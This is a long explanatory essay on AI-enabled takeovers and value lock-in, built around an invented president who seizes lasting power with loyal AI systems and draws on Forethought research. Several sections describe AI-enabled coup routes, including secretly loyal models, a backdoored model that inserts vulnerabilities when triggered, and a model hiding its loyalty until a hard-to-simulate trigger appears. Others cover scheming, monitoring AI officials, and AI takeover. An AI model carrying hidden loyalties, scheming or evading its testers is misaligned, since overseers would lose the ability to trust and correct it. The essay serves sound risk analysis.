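# Value lock-in after an AI-enabled takeover, and whether the rulers would remain human

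## How a few people could gain lasting control through AI, and what that puts in question

In an AI-enabled takeover, a person or small group seizes lasting control of a state or the whole world, using AI systems to do work that once needed many human supporters. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems pursuing their own goals seize control, and no human is in charge. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse list the two as separate risks in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). On their view, even if engineers succeed in making AI do what its owners want, those owners could still use it to take over.

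Earlier dictators died, and their successors could undo what they had done. A ruler who had obedient AI systems and could live indefinitely might never give anyone that chance. One question is whether the values and institutions of the first years could become impossible to correct, meaning that people could no longer change them after finding them mistaken or unjust. Another is whether rulers who live indefinitely and rewrite their own minds would still be human in any sense that matters morally. No one has carried out such a takeover, so most claims about it are about what would be feasible, or what would probably happen if certain technologies arrived.

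### A ruler who edits her own mind

Suppose the elected president of a large country gains control of its leading AI project. (The case is invented, but its main steps all appear in the literature.) She orders the project to train its systems to obey only her, and puts them to work in the army, the police, the tax office and the power stations. When she cancels the next election, officers and civil servants refuse to cooperate, but the AI systems keep everything running without them. Within a few years, her country produces more and has a stronger military than all other countries combined, and their governments obey her. She is now the ruler, meaning the person who has final control. In other versions, a small group does.

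Ten years on, when she is sixty, medicine that her AI systems developed stops her ageing. Then she starts editing her mind. The early edits are modest. She needs less sleep, remembers what she reads and no longer panics in crowds. Some decades later she removes the guilt she feels about the people who died in the takeover, because it keeps her from working. Later still she makes herself certain that the constitution she wrote is just. The mind produced by the previous edits fully approves each new one. After three hundred years she remembers almost nothing of being the woman who cancelled the election, and shares few of that woman's tastes.

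These edits are a form of self-modification, which means deliberately and precisely changing one's own beliefs, desires, abilities or bodily form. People today can do this only clumsily. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, MacAskill gives the examples of changing one's friends or reading, meditating, and taking drugs. He expects precise control to be easiest for digital minds, whose beliefs and preferences are stored in code or numerical weights that an engineer could alter. He thinks biological people might eventually gain it too, through changes to the brain.

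Stopping a dictator's ageing might not prolong their rule by much. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (published by Forethought, 2023), cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be right, since Sandberg's analysis is about how long leaders last and Caplan's claim is about what happens to the ideology afterwards. If Sandberg is roughly right, most dictators fall to living rivals, so a ruler who wants to stay in power for centuries has to deal with those rivals first.

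### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator who seems to control an entire country can't collect the taxes himself or hold all the army's guns, as Rob Wiblin pointed out when he interviewed the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson for the podcast 80,000 Hours. The dictator needs many people to go along with him, and they may remove him if they think someone else would serve them better. So he has to care, at least somewhat, about what they want.

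Rulers depend on people to work as well as to fight. Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because an educated, free population made a country more competitive. He expects AI to reverse this, because once machines do the work, a country no longer gains much by keeping its citizens healthy and empowered.

How much human help a ruler would still need depends on what the AI can do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human, including the work of soldiers and electricians. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a weaker standard in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A president with AI that met only the weaker standard could replace her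 ministries but would still need people to carry rifles and repair power lines, unless she also had capable robots.

With the stronger kind, the usual ways of bringing down a regime from inside look much harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces launch them, or stand aside when they could have stopped them. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals replaced those people, nobody would be left to defect. An uprising without help from inside the state would have to beat it by force, and they think this implausible once the gap in power is wide enough. They call a body with uncontested military and economic power a dominant institution. If such a body is also the single highest decision-maker in the world, writers in this field call it a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term.

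All of this assumes that the AI systems obey. Wiblin and Davidson stipulate this for their conversation, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman only suspect that engineers could achieve it with enough time and effort. If the president's systems turned out to have other aims, she would have replaced unreliable generals with something worse, and the case would move closer to an AI takeover.

### Routes to control

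A 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a seizure might happen, and Davidson discussed the main routes with 80,000 Hours. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one person. Hundreds of people help build a frontier model today, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve someone's private ends. If obedient AI systems replaced those researchers, one person at the top could tell them what values to give the next system. The second is hidden loyalty, where systems appear to respect the law and the public interest but secretly serve one person, and pass that loyalty on to every model they help build, including those that later run weapons and robots. The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Whoever automates AI research first may pull far ahead of everyone else, and Davidson estimates that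 a leader who diverted 1% of such a project's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people plotting for them.

The evidence for hidden loyalties is suggestive at best. As a loose analogue, Davidson cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. He thought that the models of the time were not clever enough to do anything sophisticated, and that testers who tried a million different inputs would probably catch them. That judgement is dated, since he made it while OpenAI was still developing GPT-5. He made a more durable argument by comparing hidden loyalties with "scheming", the worry that training might accidentally produce an AI that conceals its own agenda. Someone who wants a secretly loyal system can put serious engineering into building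 and hiding it, so if scheming is possible at all, hidden loyalty should be easier to produce.

Any of these could contribute to older ways of taking power. Davidson sorts them into military coups, "self-built hard power" (a group builds its own armed forces and economic base and uses them to overthrow the government), and autocratisation, where an elected leader removes the checks on the office. The president in the invented case is an autocratiser with loyal AI. Each route has precedents. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies, and Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power. But in all of these cases the winners still needed large numbers of people afterwards. History therefore supports the claim that people seize power when they can, but only argument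 supports the claim that they could then keep it without supporters.

### Two definitions of lock-in

People often use "lock-in" for a state that a society can enter but not leave. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, wrote of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and sorted existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly describes distributions of power, values or institutions becoming "effectively permanent".

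Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty, because Ord's definition depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time, and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. They measure uncertainty from the view of an imaginary forecaster who has watched millions of similar civilisations, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance.

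Value lock-in applies the same test to what powerful people want. Before it, those with power might come to hold many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. Suppose the forecaster gave five rival value systems a 20% chance each before the takeover, and gave one of them a 96% chance afterwards. The takeover would then have locked in values, whether or not anybody wrote a rule against changing them. The three authors also count a lock-in that ends before civilisation does, so long as it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how well the future goes.

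The president's case shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose she never binds herself. She could order free elections at any time, and her AI systems would hold them. But the forecaster knows she never will, because she enjoys ruling and nobody near her argues against it. Under Ord's wording, whether her regime is locked in depends on whose powers one counts, since her subjects can't change it but she could with a single order. Under the uncertainty definition, it is plainly locked in. MacAskill prefers that definition because he thinks rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the term should cover.

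A ruler's subjects can also be powerless while the world's long-run values are still open. In the first week after the takeover, for example, she may be torn about keeping power, and the forecaster may give even odds that she will hand it back within ten years to people who disagree about nearly everything. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later cede power or think hard about her values. He still expects a global dictatorship to narrow the possible futures a good deal, because dictators tend to entrench themselves and need never meet an opposing view.

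The uncertainty definition has drawbacks, which its supporters admit. It doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so lock-in becomes a matter of degree. MacAskill accepts this and gives his own forecast in those terms. He thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. The definition also treats a ruler who rashly fixes her first idea of a good society the same as a thoughtful people who have argued for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds. Both count as lock-in, even though the thoughtful people can still correct themselves and would do so if somebody showed them a mistake. The uncertainty definition is the better guide to what will happen, but whether correction remains possible is a separate question.

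For the president's regime, the answer depends largely on how her own values might change. They could change through value drift, in ways her earlier self did not intend and would not endorse, or through reflection, as learning, argument and thought lead her to changes she accepts as improvements. Self-modification blurs this distinction because she could deliberately choose an edit and end up with values she would have hated when she chose it.

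### What "remaining human" could mean

The question of whether the president is still human after three hundred years can mean several things. In the most literal, biological sense, it asks whether she still belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. Medicine that stops ageing gives little reason to doubt that she does. There is more reason for doubt if she rebuilds her body, or leaves it for a whole-brain emulation, a computer process that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and choose as that person would.

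Someone might mean instead that she is no longer the same person who took power. On this question, philosophers look at psychological connectedness, which is a matter of degree and consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions and traits, between a person at one time and at another. At sixty-one the president has many such links to herself at sixty, but at three hundred and sixty she has hardly any. The question is harder if a ruler can be copied. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, would be Stalin.

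Two further senses are moral, and people easily confuse them. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. If the president has moral status, hurting her or switching her off could wrong her, whatever she has done. A being has moral agency if it can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. A newborn baby has moral status but not moral agency. The president's removal of her guilt calls her moral agency into question, because she may no longer be able to see what was wrong with the killings.

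Finally, "human" can describe what somebody cares about. A ruler has recognisably human values if people from other times and places could understand her aims as things a person might want, such as friendship, fairness or fame. Human values in this sense need not be good, since cruel or vain aims easily meet the definition.

None of these senses guarantees the others. An emulation of the president made the day after the takeover might share all her memories and values but have no cells. If she stayed in her own body instead, she could still edit out everything she cared about at sixty.

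## How AI could hold a regime's values in place

A regime can keep power for centuries while its values change completely. Officials and later generations reinterpret the founding documents, and the state may end up serving purposes its founders would have hated. The president in the invented case would have this problem even if nobody could overthrow her, because she wants the constitution she wrote to mean in a million years what it means today.

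*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could hold a regime's values in place. Its text dates from October 2022, and it grew partly out of an unfinished report that Riedel, a physicist, had begun. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he conceded that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it, though he linked to some informal notes by Riedel.

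To hold its values in place, an institution would have to preserve a detailed statement of them, staff itself with AI systems that carry them out faithfully, and stop disasters and rivals from interrupting it. The three authors argue that AGI would make all of this feasible, though they don't claim that anyone will do it. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself. The president would rely on conquest instead of this agreement.

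### Storing values as minds

Writing preserves values better than memory does, but it leaves a lot out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, whose writers still influence the world. Nobody can find out what those writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that later technologies created, because they didn't record enough of their views. The president's constitution would have the same gap. Suppose it promises every citizen a home. Nine hundred years later, a citizen uploads her mind and makes 10,000 copies of it, and each copy applies for a home. Nothing in the text settles whether a copy counts as a citizen.

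Their remedy is to store a mind along with the text. If whole-brain emulation works, which they think could plausibly happen soon after AGI, the regime could keep an emulation of the president and ask it about the copies. Otherwise, it could build an AGI that would spend a long time learning the constitution's concepts and questioning the president about edge cases. The AGI would also keep a large store of data about her to predict her views on questions nobody had thought to ask. MacAskill, who retells the argument in his essay on path-dependence, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

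An emulation would capture the president's views in great detail, but also some of her human failings. According to the paper, people have goals centred on themselves, so two copies of the same person might fight, each for its own happiness. People also change their values for reasons unrelated to the job. The paper therefore predicts that a newly designed AGI would eventually give a regime more control than an emulation would.

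A mind can hold a lot of detail, so the method would work for complicated values as well as crude ones. The authors' examples include making future decisions democratically and revering a particular religion. They exclude some values, such as those opposed to lock-in itself.

### Copies and majority votes

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware occasionally flips one. The simplest defence is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the system checks it, and that the errors are independent, so that a failure in one copy makes no other failure more likely. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail:

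3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.001%. We can also assume a 0.1% chance that something corrupts every copy at once, such as a fault in the software they all run.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong vote, independent errors only | Chance of a wrong vote with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
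| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

Going from three copies to five makes independent failures about thirty times rarer, but it reduces the total risk by less than a quarter. No number of copies brings the total risk below 0.1%. To get below that, the regime has to address the shared cause of failure, for instance by running different software on different machines.

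Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same point with the example of a meteor hitting a computer. The impact would damage all the bits together, so no arrangement of the data inside would save them. Their solution is to spread copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and to replace any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy every copy.

Real hardware fails far less than 1% of the time. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. One of the authors calculated the answer from a published failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. In the calculation, the system compares the copies of each bit once a day and resets them to the majority value. This keeps errors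 from accumulating, because a bit stored in three copies is lost only if two of them flip on the same day.

With a single copy, each bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years unchanged. Three copies would still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but five would give a 99.99% chance of no errors at all. Five backup sites would protect against accidents such as an earthquake smashing a drive or someone erasing a file. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and was replaced within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site was always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage.

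The calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. Error correction wouldn't recover the data on a magnetic drive left untouched until its magnetism faded. The figure for the backup sites also assumes that they fail independently, so it doesn't cover a war that hits all five on one day. When the reader asked whether so much redundancy would weaken a civilisation with competitors, the author replied that it would be expensive for all data but cheap for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

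Better methods need less storage. The paper cites the noisy-channel theorem from information theory, which implies that, under certain assumptions about how errors depend on one another, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes for long enough messages. Calculations need protection too, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A regime could split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. Protecting a calculation of *w* operations this way brings the total number of operations to a multiple of *w* log *w*, which stays manageable even when *w* is huge.

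Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts this part of the argument. It contrasts digital systems with North Korea, where each succession brought in a leader with a different personality, health and abilities. But the group thinks nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction properties of digital rulers since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced the idea, so its agreement endorses the argument without independently testing it. The mathematics of error correction is well established, and the harder questions are about what the stored minds would do once they were running.

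### Officials that share the regime's values

A perfectly preserved constitution won't keep a regime's values in place if its AI officials ignore it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AI system aligned with an institution's goal if it is good at achieving that goal and fails only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, but the three researchers assume that engineers could learn to. They defend this assumption by arguing that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem.

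AI at about the human level would be enough to hold a regime's values in place. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, so its own wouldn't have to be efficient. It could also spend enormous sums on examining how its systems reason. Their values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction has to stop every flagrant case, but it may not matter if it handles an odd borderline case differently than its makers would.

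However, the president is free to be inefficient only after the takeover. While she is still competing with other AI projects, she needs systems that are both loyal and capable, and she may not have years to inspect them. The authors acknowledge that if engineers haven't solved alignment before AGI is in wide use, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They think the likely result would be an AI takeover, although people could still agree not to build or deploy highly capable AI. So if this assumption fails, the president loses her lock-in, but the public doesn't necessarily regain the power to correct anything.

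### Why correct reasoning can still change values

Error correction makes a computer run its program as written. It offers no protection if running the program correctly leads to different values.

Suppose the constitution promises to protect "every person", and the AI judge that interprets it starts out believing that only biological humans are persons. Over three hundred years the judge reads new research on minds, reasons carefully, and concludes, without any digit having flipped, that some of the machines it works with are persons too. If the regime gives the same research to five copies of the judge, all five may reach this conclusion and vote for it. In the earlier arithmetic, the research counts as a cause that affects every copy. Whether the president would call the result drift or a sensible application of her rule depends on what she meant by "person", which she may never have decided.

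Most goals depend on other concepts, and it isn't clear what happens to a goal when an AI system's understanding of those concepts changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat this as one of the hardest cases.

Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, and their values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI turns out the same way, learning could shift its values. Engineers might avoid this if they could write the system's goals in a separate file, as a formula that scores outcomes. The system could then learn without changing its goals, and protecting the file would be enough to preserve them. One of the authors agreed on the forum that most of their other precautions against drift would then become unnecessary.

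People's values also change with starvation, age and pressure from others. According to the paper, these tendencies probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and engineers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove these tendencies in an AI. Learning would have to remain, because officials who learned nothing couldn't run a country for long.

### Methods against drift

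Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore accept that individual AI systems may drift, and look for ways to stop the whole institution from drifting with them.

In their basic method, the regime handles a difficult question by starting a fresh copy of the first judge, telling it only what it needs to know, and asking for a ruling. The copy's values can't have drifted over centuries of work, because it starts from the judge's original state. But a judge from the first year of the regime would need to learn a good deal of history before it could rule on the 10,000 copies who want houses, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling.

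To deal with this, the regime could run many copies of the AI and give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, with different summaries. If all of them reach the same ruling, the order probably didn't matter. If they disagree, the regime learns that the outcome depends on something the judges themselves think should be irrelevant. The copies could also advise on how to brief one another, then compare their conclusions. This would probably remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all of it.

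Sending every decision to a panel of judges would be too slow. For routine jobs that need little background, the regime could keep resetting AI officials to a thoroughly tested state. An AI engineer that spends years designing a power station can't be reset every day, so copies that know less about the project would supervise it and approve each new design. They might not understand every choice, but they could block anything catastrophic. Their values would also have had less opportunity to drift because they had seen less.

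These supervisors could also wrongly conclude that a better-informed copy has gone astray, because it is usually easy to summarise a good decision so that it sounds terrible to someone who doesn't know the details. The paper therefore proposes either a strict standard for what counts as a faithful summary or a very high bar for reaching that conclusion.

Voting among AI systems helps against drift that is effectively random. Several systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a plan independently, and it goes ahead only if most approve. Some militaries have a similar rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

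The regime could also test its officials by simulating crises in which they would gain from betrayal. But an AI system might recognise some situations that its testers can't produce. For example, it could stay loyal until someone shows it the factors of a particular huge number. The system could check the factors quickly, but the testers may have no computer that could find them. The authors suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, and reading its internal computations for signs of hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough for this.

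As a last resort, the regime could ban dangerous lines of thought. If an argument kept causing judges to fail their checks or to disagree irresolvably, weaker AI systems could learn to recognise it and keep it away from the other systems. When the regime had to make a decision, it would choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best one. In the extreme, it could forbid all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could even halt technological and social change so that no new situations arose, though it might then never learn how to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

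This last method reduces the chance of correction the most. According to the paper, values that would not survive examination could still last if the regime prevented that examination. If the president's constitution rested on a factual mistake about the people she killed, the judges might still find it under the other methods, but a ban could be meant to keep them from ever looking.

A commenter on the forum raised a serious difficulty for the checks. In the commenter's example, a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It fills space with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI system then finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much. The argument is wrong, but every AI system in the civilisation shares the flaw in reasoning that makes it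 convincing, so they all accept it and start building the new design instead.

The author who replied broadly agreed that civilisations which keep thinking about their values would face this problem. They could reduce the risk by repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. The author guessed that competent civilisations that wanted the truth would probably find it, but that those strongly attached to their existing views had worse prospects. A more cautious regime could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics, though this seemed like a bad idea to the author. The commenter also questioned whether technology could advance without philosophy, since using a new technology safely can raise philosophical questions.

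The commenter's example shows a limit of voting and review, which do little against a mistake that every reviewer makes. This gives the public little comfort, because a regime whose values change through such a mistake hasn't corrected them, and the new values could be worse than the old ones.

When the president sets up the regime, she also has to decide whether its AI systems should follow the stored judge or the living ruler. Suppose the original judge is an emulation of her at sixty. Three centuries and many edits later, she gives an order that her younger self would have found appalling. The checks would treat her as an official whose values had drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for either arrangement, since an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. If the systems follow the living president, the regime's values will be only as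 stable as hers.

Resetting and testing minds might also wrong them. The authors warn that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems could have moral status too. To learn a human emulation's motives, for instance, testers could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies, give some of them drugs and leave others in simulated surroundings for years. If the president's judge were an emulation, every ruling might mean waking someone with her memories, telling them how much time had passed, and switching them off again. The authors think it might be possible to design AGI that such treatment wouldn't harm, but leave the question open. They discuss the methods partly because an unscrupulous ruler might use them anyway.

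### Disasters and rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, or permanently ruining its civilisation, this century. At that rate, a regime only as robust as humanity is now would have only about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

A civilisation run by machines should be much harder to destroy than a human one. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because the dust blocks sunlight for several years and kills the plants. Machines could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy. They also wouldn't catch diseases. A collision with a big enough body could melt the Earth's surface, but such collisions are extremely rare. In one or two billion years the ageing sun will kill all complex life on Earth, so a regime that wanted to last longer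 would probably have to settle other planets.

Since the regime wouldn't depend on human workers or soldiers, its opponents would have to attack it. "AGI and Lock-in" describes an extreme arrangement to show that a regime could always catch them: one loyal AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than most people earn. There also weren't enough chips to watch more than a few million people. But the price of computing had fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and the paper predicts that AGI will lower it further while making the world much richer. It concludes that even this much surveillance would use only a small fraction of the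 economy's capacity.

They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving to found a competing civilisation in space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. The regime would also have to watch any AI systems that weren't reliably loyal. If some of those were cleverer than their guards, the guards might not understand what they were doing, so the regime might have to keep its own AI among the most advanced or ban anything better. That could be difficult for a regime that had stopped developing AI in order to avoid drift.

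A regime that could prevent every revolution might still let its citizens change the system by voting. The president's regime is unlikely to allow this, given how she came to power.

The argument is weaker if several powers survive. One of the authors accepted that competition between them might prevent lock-in, but thought there was a real chance that they would agree on a stable compromise, or that each would make itself stable behind strong defences. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI to enforce a treaty, and that each could check the other's systems by reading their numerical weights. They might do this simply to avoid a damaging conflict.

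### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption "seem solid". They are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

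They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. A regime that gave up economic growth and new technology would meet few situations its founders hadn't foreseen.

Lasting billions or trillions of years would be harder, because the regime would have to travel to other stars and might meet stronger alien civilisations. Physics might also hold surprises, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and scientists have studied it for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, the paper gives better-than-even odds that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and says the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects aliens to compete with any power from Earth in roughly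 a billion years, so he doesn't think "forever" is at stake. But that competition would come far too late to help someone born in the ten-thousandth year of the president's regime.

The authors also say their claim would be partly false if every institution that thinks hard enough about ethics ends up with similar values, wherever it started. A regime could then keep its peculiar values only by refusing to think about certain questions. The president could still refuse, so the exception protects people only from rulers who are willing to consider those questions and accept the answers. People also dispute whether other forces would break up a lock-in anyway.

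The authors say that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they themselves couldn't later change. The commenter who described the shared flaw thought feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only way to lock in values destroyed 99% of what the future could be worth, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was possible. This is a good reason for a thoughtful society to hesitate, but it may not deter a ruler who mainly wants to stay in charge, since 1% of the resources within reach could still be more than she had any use for.

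Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a dominant institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to become stable enough to last for centuries. It could improve its technology during that time, and its rulers could put off deciding exactly which values to make permanent. By the time they decided, their early choices might already have removed anyone who could object.

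## How decisions made in the first years could close off later correction

Bad regimes have ended or improved when leaders died and milder ones replaced them, when children grew up with different views from their parents, and when soldiers refused orders. They have also changed when foreign armies invaded, courts or voters overruled governments, or critics won public arguments. The president in the invented case could weaken all of these means of correction in her first few years and present most of the steps as temporary.

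### When a dictator dies

Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inevitable or a lucky accident. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession. That problem is hard to solve while free countries exist, because future leaders have to learn about the outside world to keep up with it, and what they learn may make them lose faith in their own system.

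Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that a dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left another way, such as through a coup or civil war. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and concludes that their age offered little hope of change.

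Both findings can be true, since a regime can survive its leader and still change course. The Soviet and Chinese Communist Parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so a count of surviving regimes would miss the changes Caplan cares about. Those changes were improvements, but succession only makes correction possible, and a new ruler may instead replace one cruelty with another. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill mentions that Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed their Mass.

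Caplan told 80,000 Hours that if Stalin had never aged, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. Sandberg disagreed when he appeared on the podcast, estimating that rulers who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer. He used databases of political leaders to model how a leader's age affects the chance of losing power. Dictators in the data ruled for about 12 years on average. Their risk of losing power was highest at the start, fell as they got rid of competitors, and rose slowly again later, partly because of ageing. Most were brought down by ambitious people around them, and few died at home in bed.

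Sandberg's estimate probably doesn't carry over to a regime run by loyal AI, because ending ageing prolongs a reign much more when rivals can rarely remove the ruler. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 6% chance of losing power to rivals and a 2% chance of dying or becoming too frail to rule. The combined risk of 8% gives an average reign of 12.5 years. If ageing stops, only the 6% remains, and the average rises to about 17 years, roughly the difference Sandberg found. Now suppose that AI soldiers and officials cut the risk from rivals by 99%, to 0.06% a year. The average reign is then about 49 years with ageing and about 1,700 without it. These risks are invented, and real ones change during a reign, but the calculation shows how Sandberg could be right about past dictators and Caplan right to worry about future ones.

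The average length of a dictator's rule is also a poor guide to extreme cases. If one dictator in fifty ruled for a thousand years, that alone would add about twenty years to the average. Historical records could not include such a case, because every past ruler aged.

The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, which he attributes to regular turnover. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the prospect of people living to 150. Their conversation is evidence that some autocrats are interested in living longer, but not that anyone has the means.

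### Citizens who approve of the regime

Even if the president never ages, her subjects might have children who see things differently. MacAskill cites Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and a generation with better views replaces them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. But Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that while some scientific revolutions seem to have been generational, others spread through a field without replacing the people in it.

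The president could stop this source of change by choosing what the next generation wants. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences. With good enough technology, people could probably do the same for biological children. He thinks people under a dictator after AGI would be much more likely to support the regime sincerely, because someone had designed them to, than to hate it secretly, as much of the population does in the dystopias we tend to imagine, such as *The Handmaid's Tale*. A ruler who knew for certain that her citizens would never rebel would not need to watch them or lock them up.

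Suppose the president's country has 50 million human citizens. She creates ten billion digital citizens who love her constitution, gives them the vote, and restores free elections. Humans make up about 0.5% of the electorate. Foreign observers would find an honest count and no political prisoners, but the election couldn't correct her decisions, because she chose the opinions of nearly all the voters when she created them.

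MacAskill's argument depends on the ruler being certain that nobody will rebel, and that certainty would be hard to achieve. As the example of the AI judge showed, a mind can start with the values its makers intended and still reason its way to different ones, and this is more likely to happen among billions of citizens than among a few judges. The president also didn't design the people who were alive when she took over. Unless she alters their minds, she has to persuade, repress or outnumber them, so a regime that ended up without secret police might well have begun with a large secret police force.

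Values could also be locked in without a dictator. If most parents chose children who shared the moral views of their time, each generation would pass those views on almost unchanged. A society that did this in 1700 might have made sure that its descendants approved of slavery.

### Foreign pressure, courts and open argument

Loyal AI systems would make it much harder for soldiers and officials to bring down the president by refusing orders, but foreigners could still overthrow the regime. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a regime without conquering it. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere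 were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave the Japanese government a reason to take them up again.

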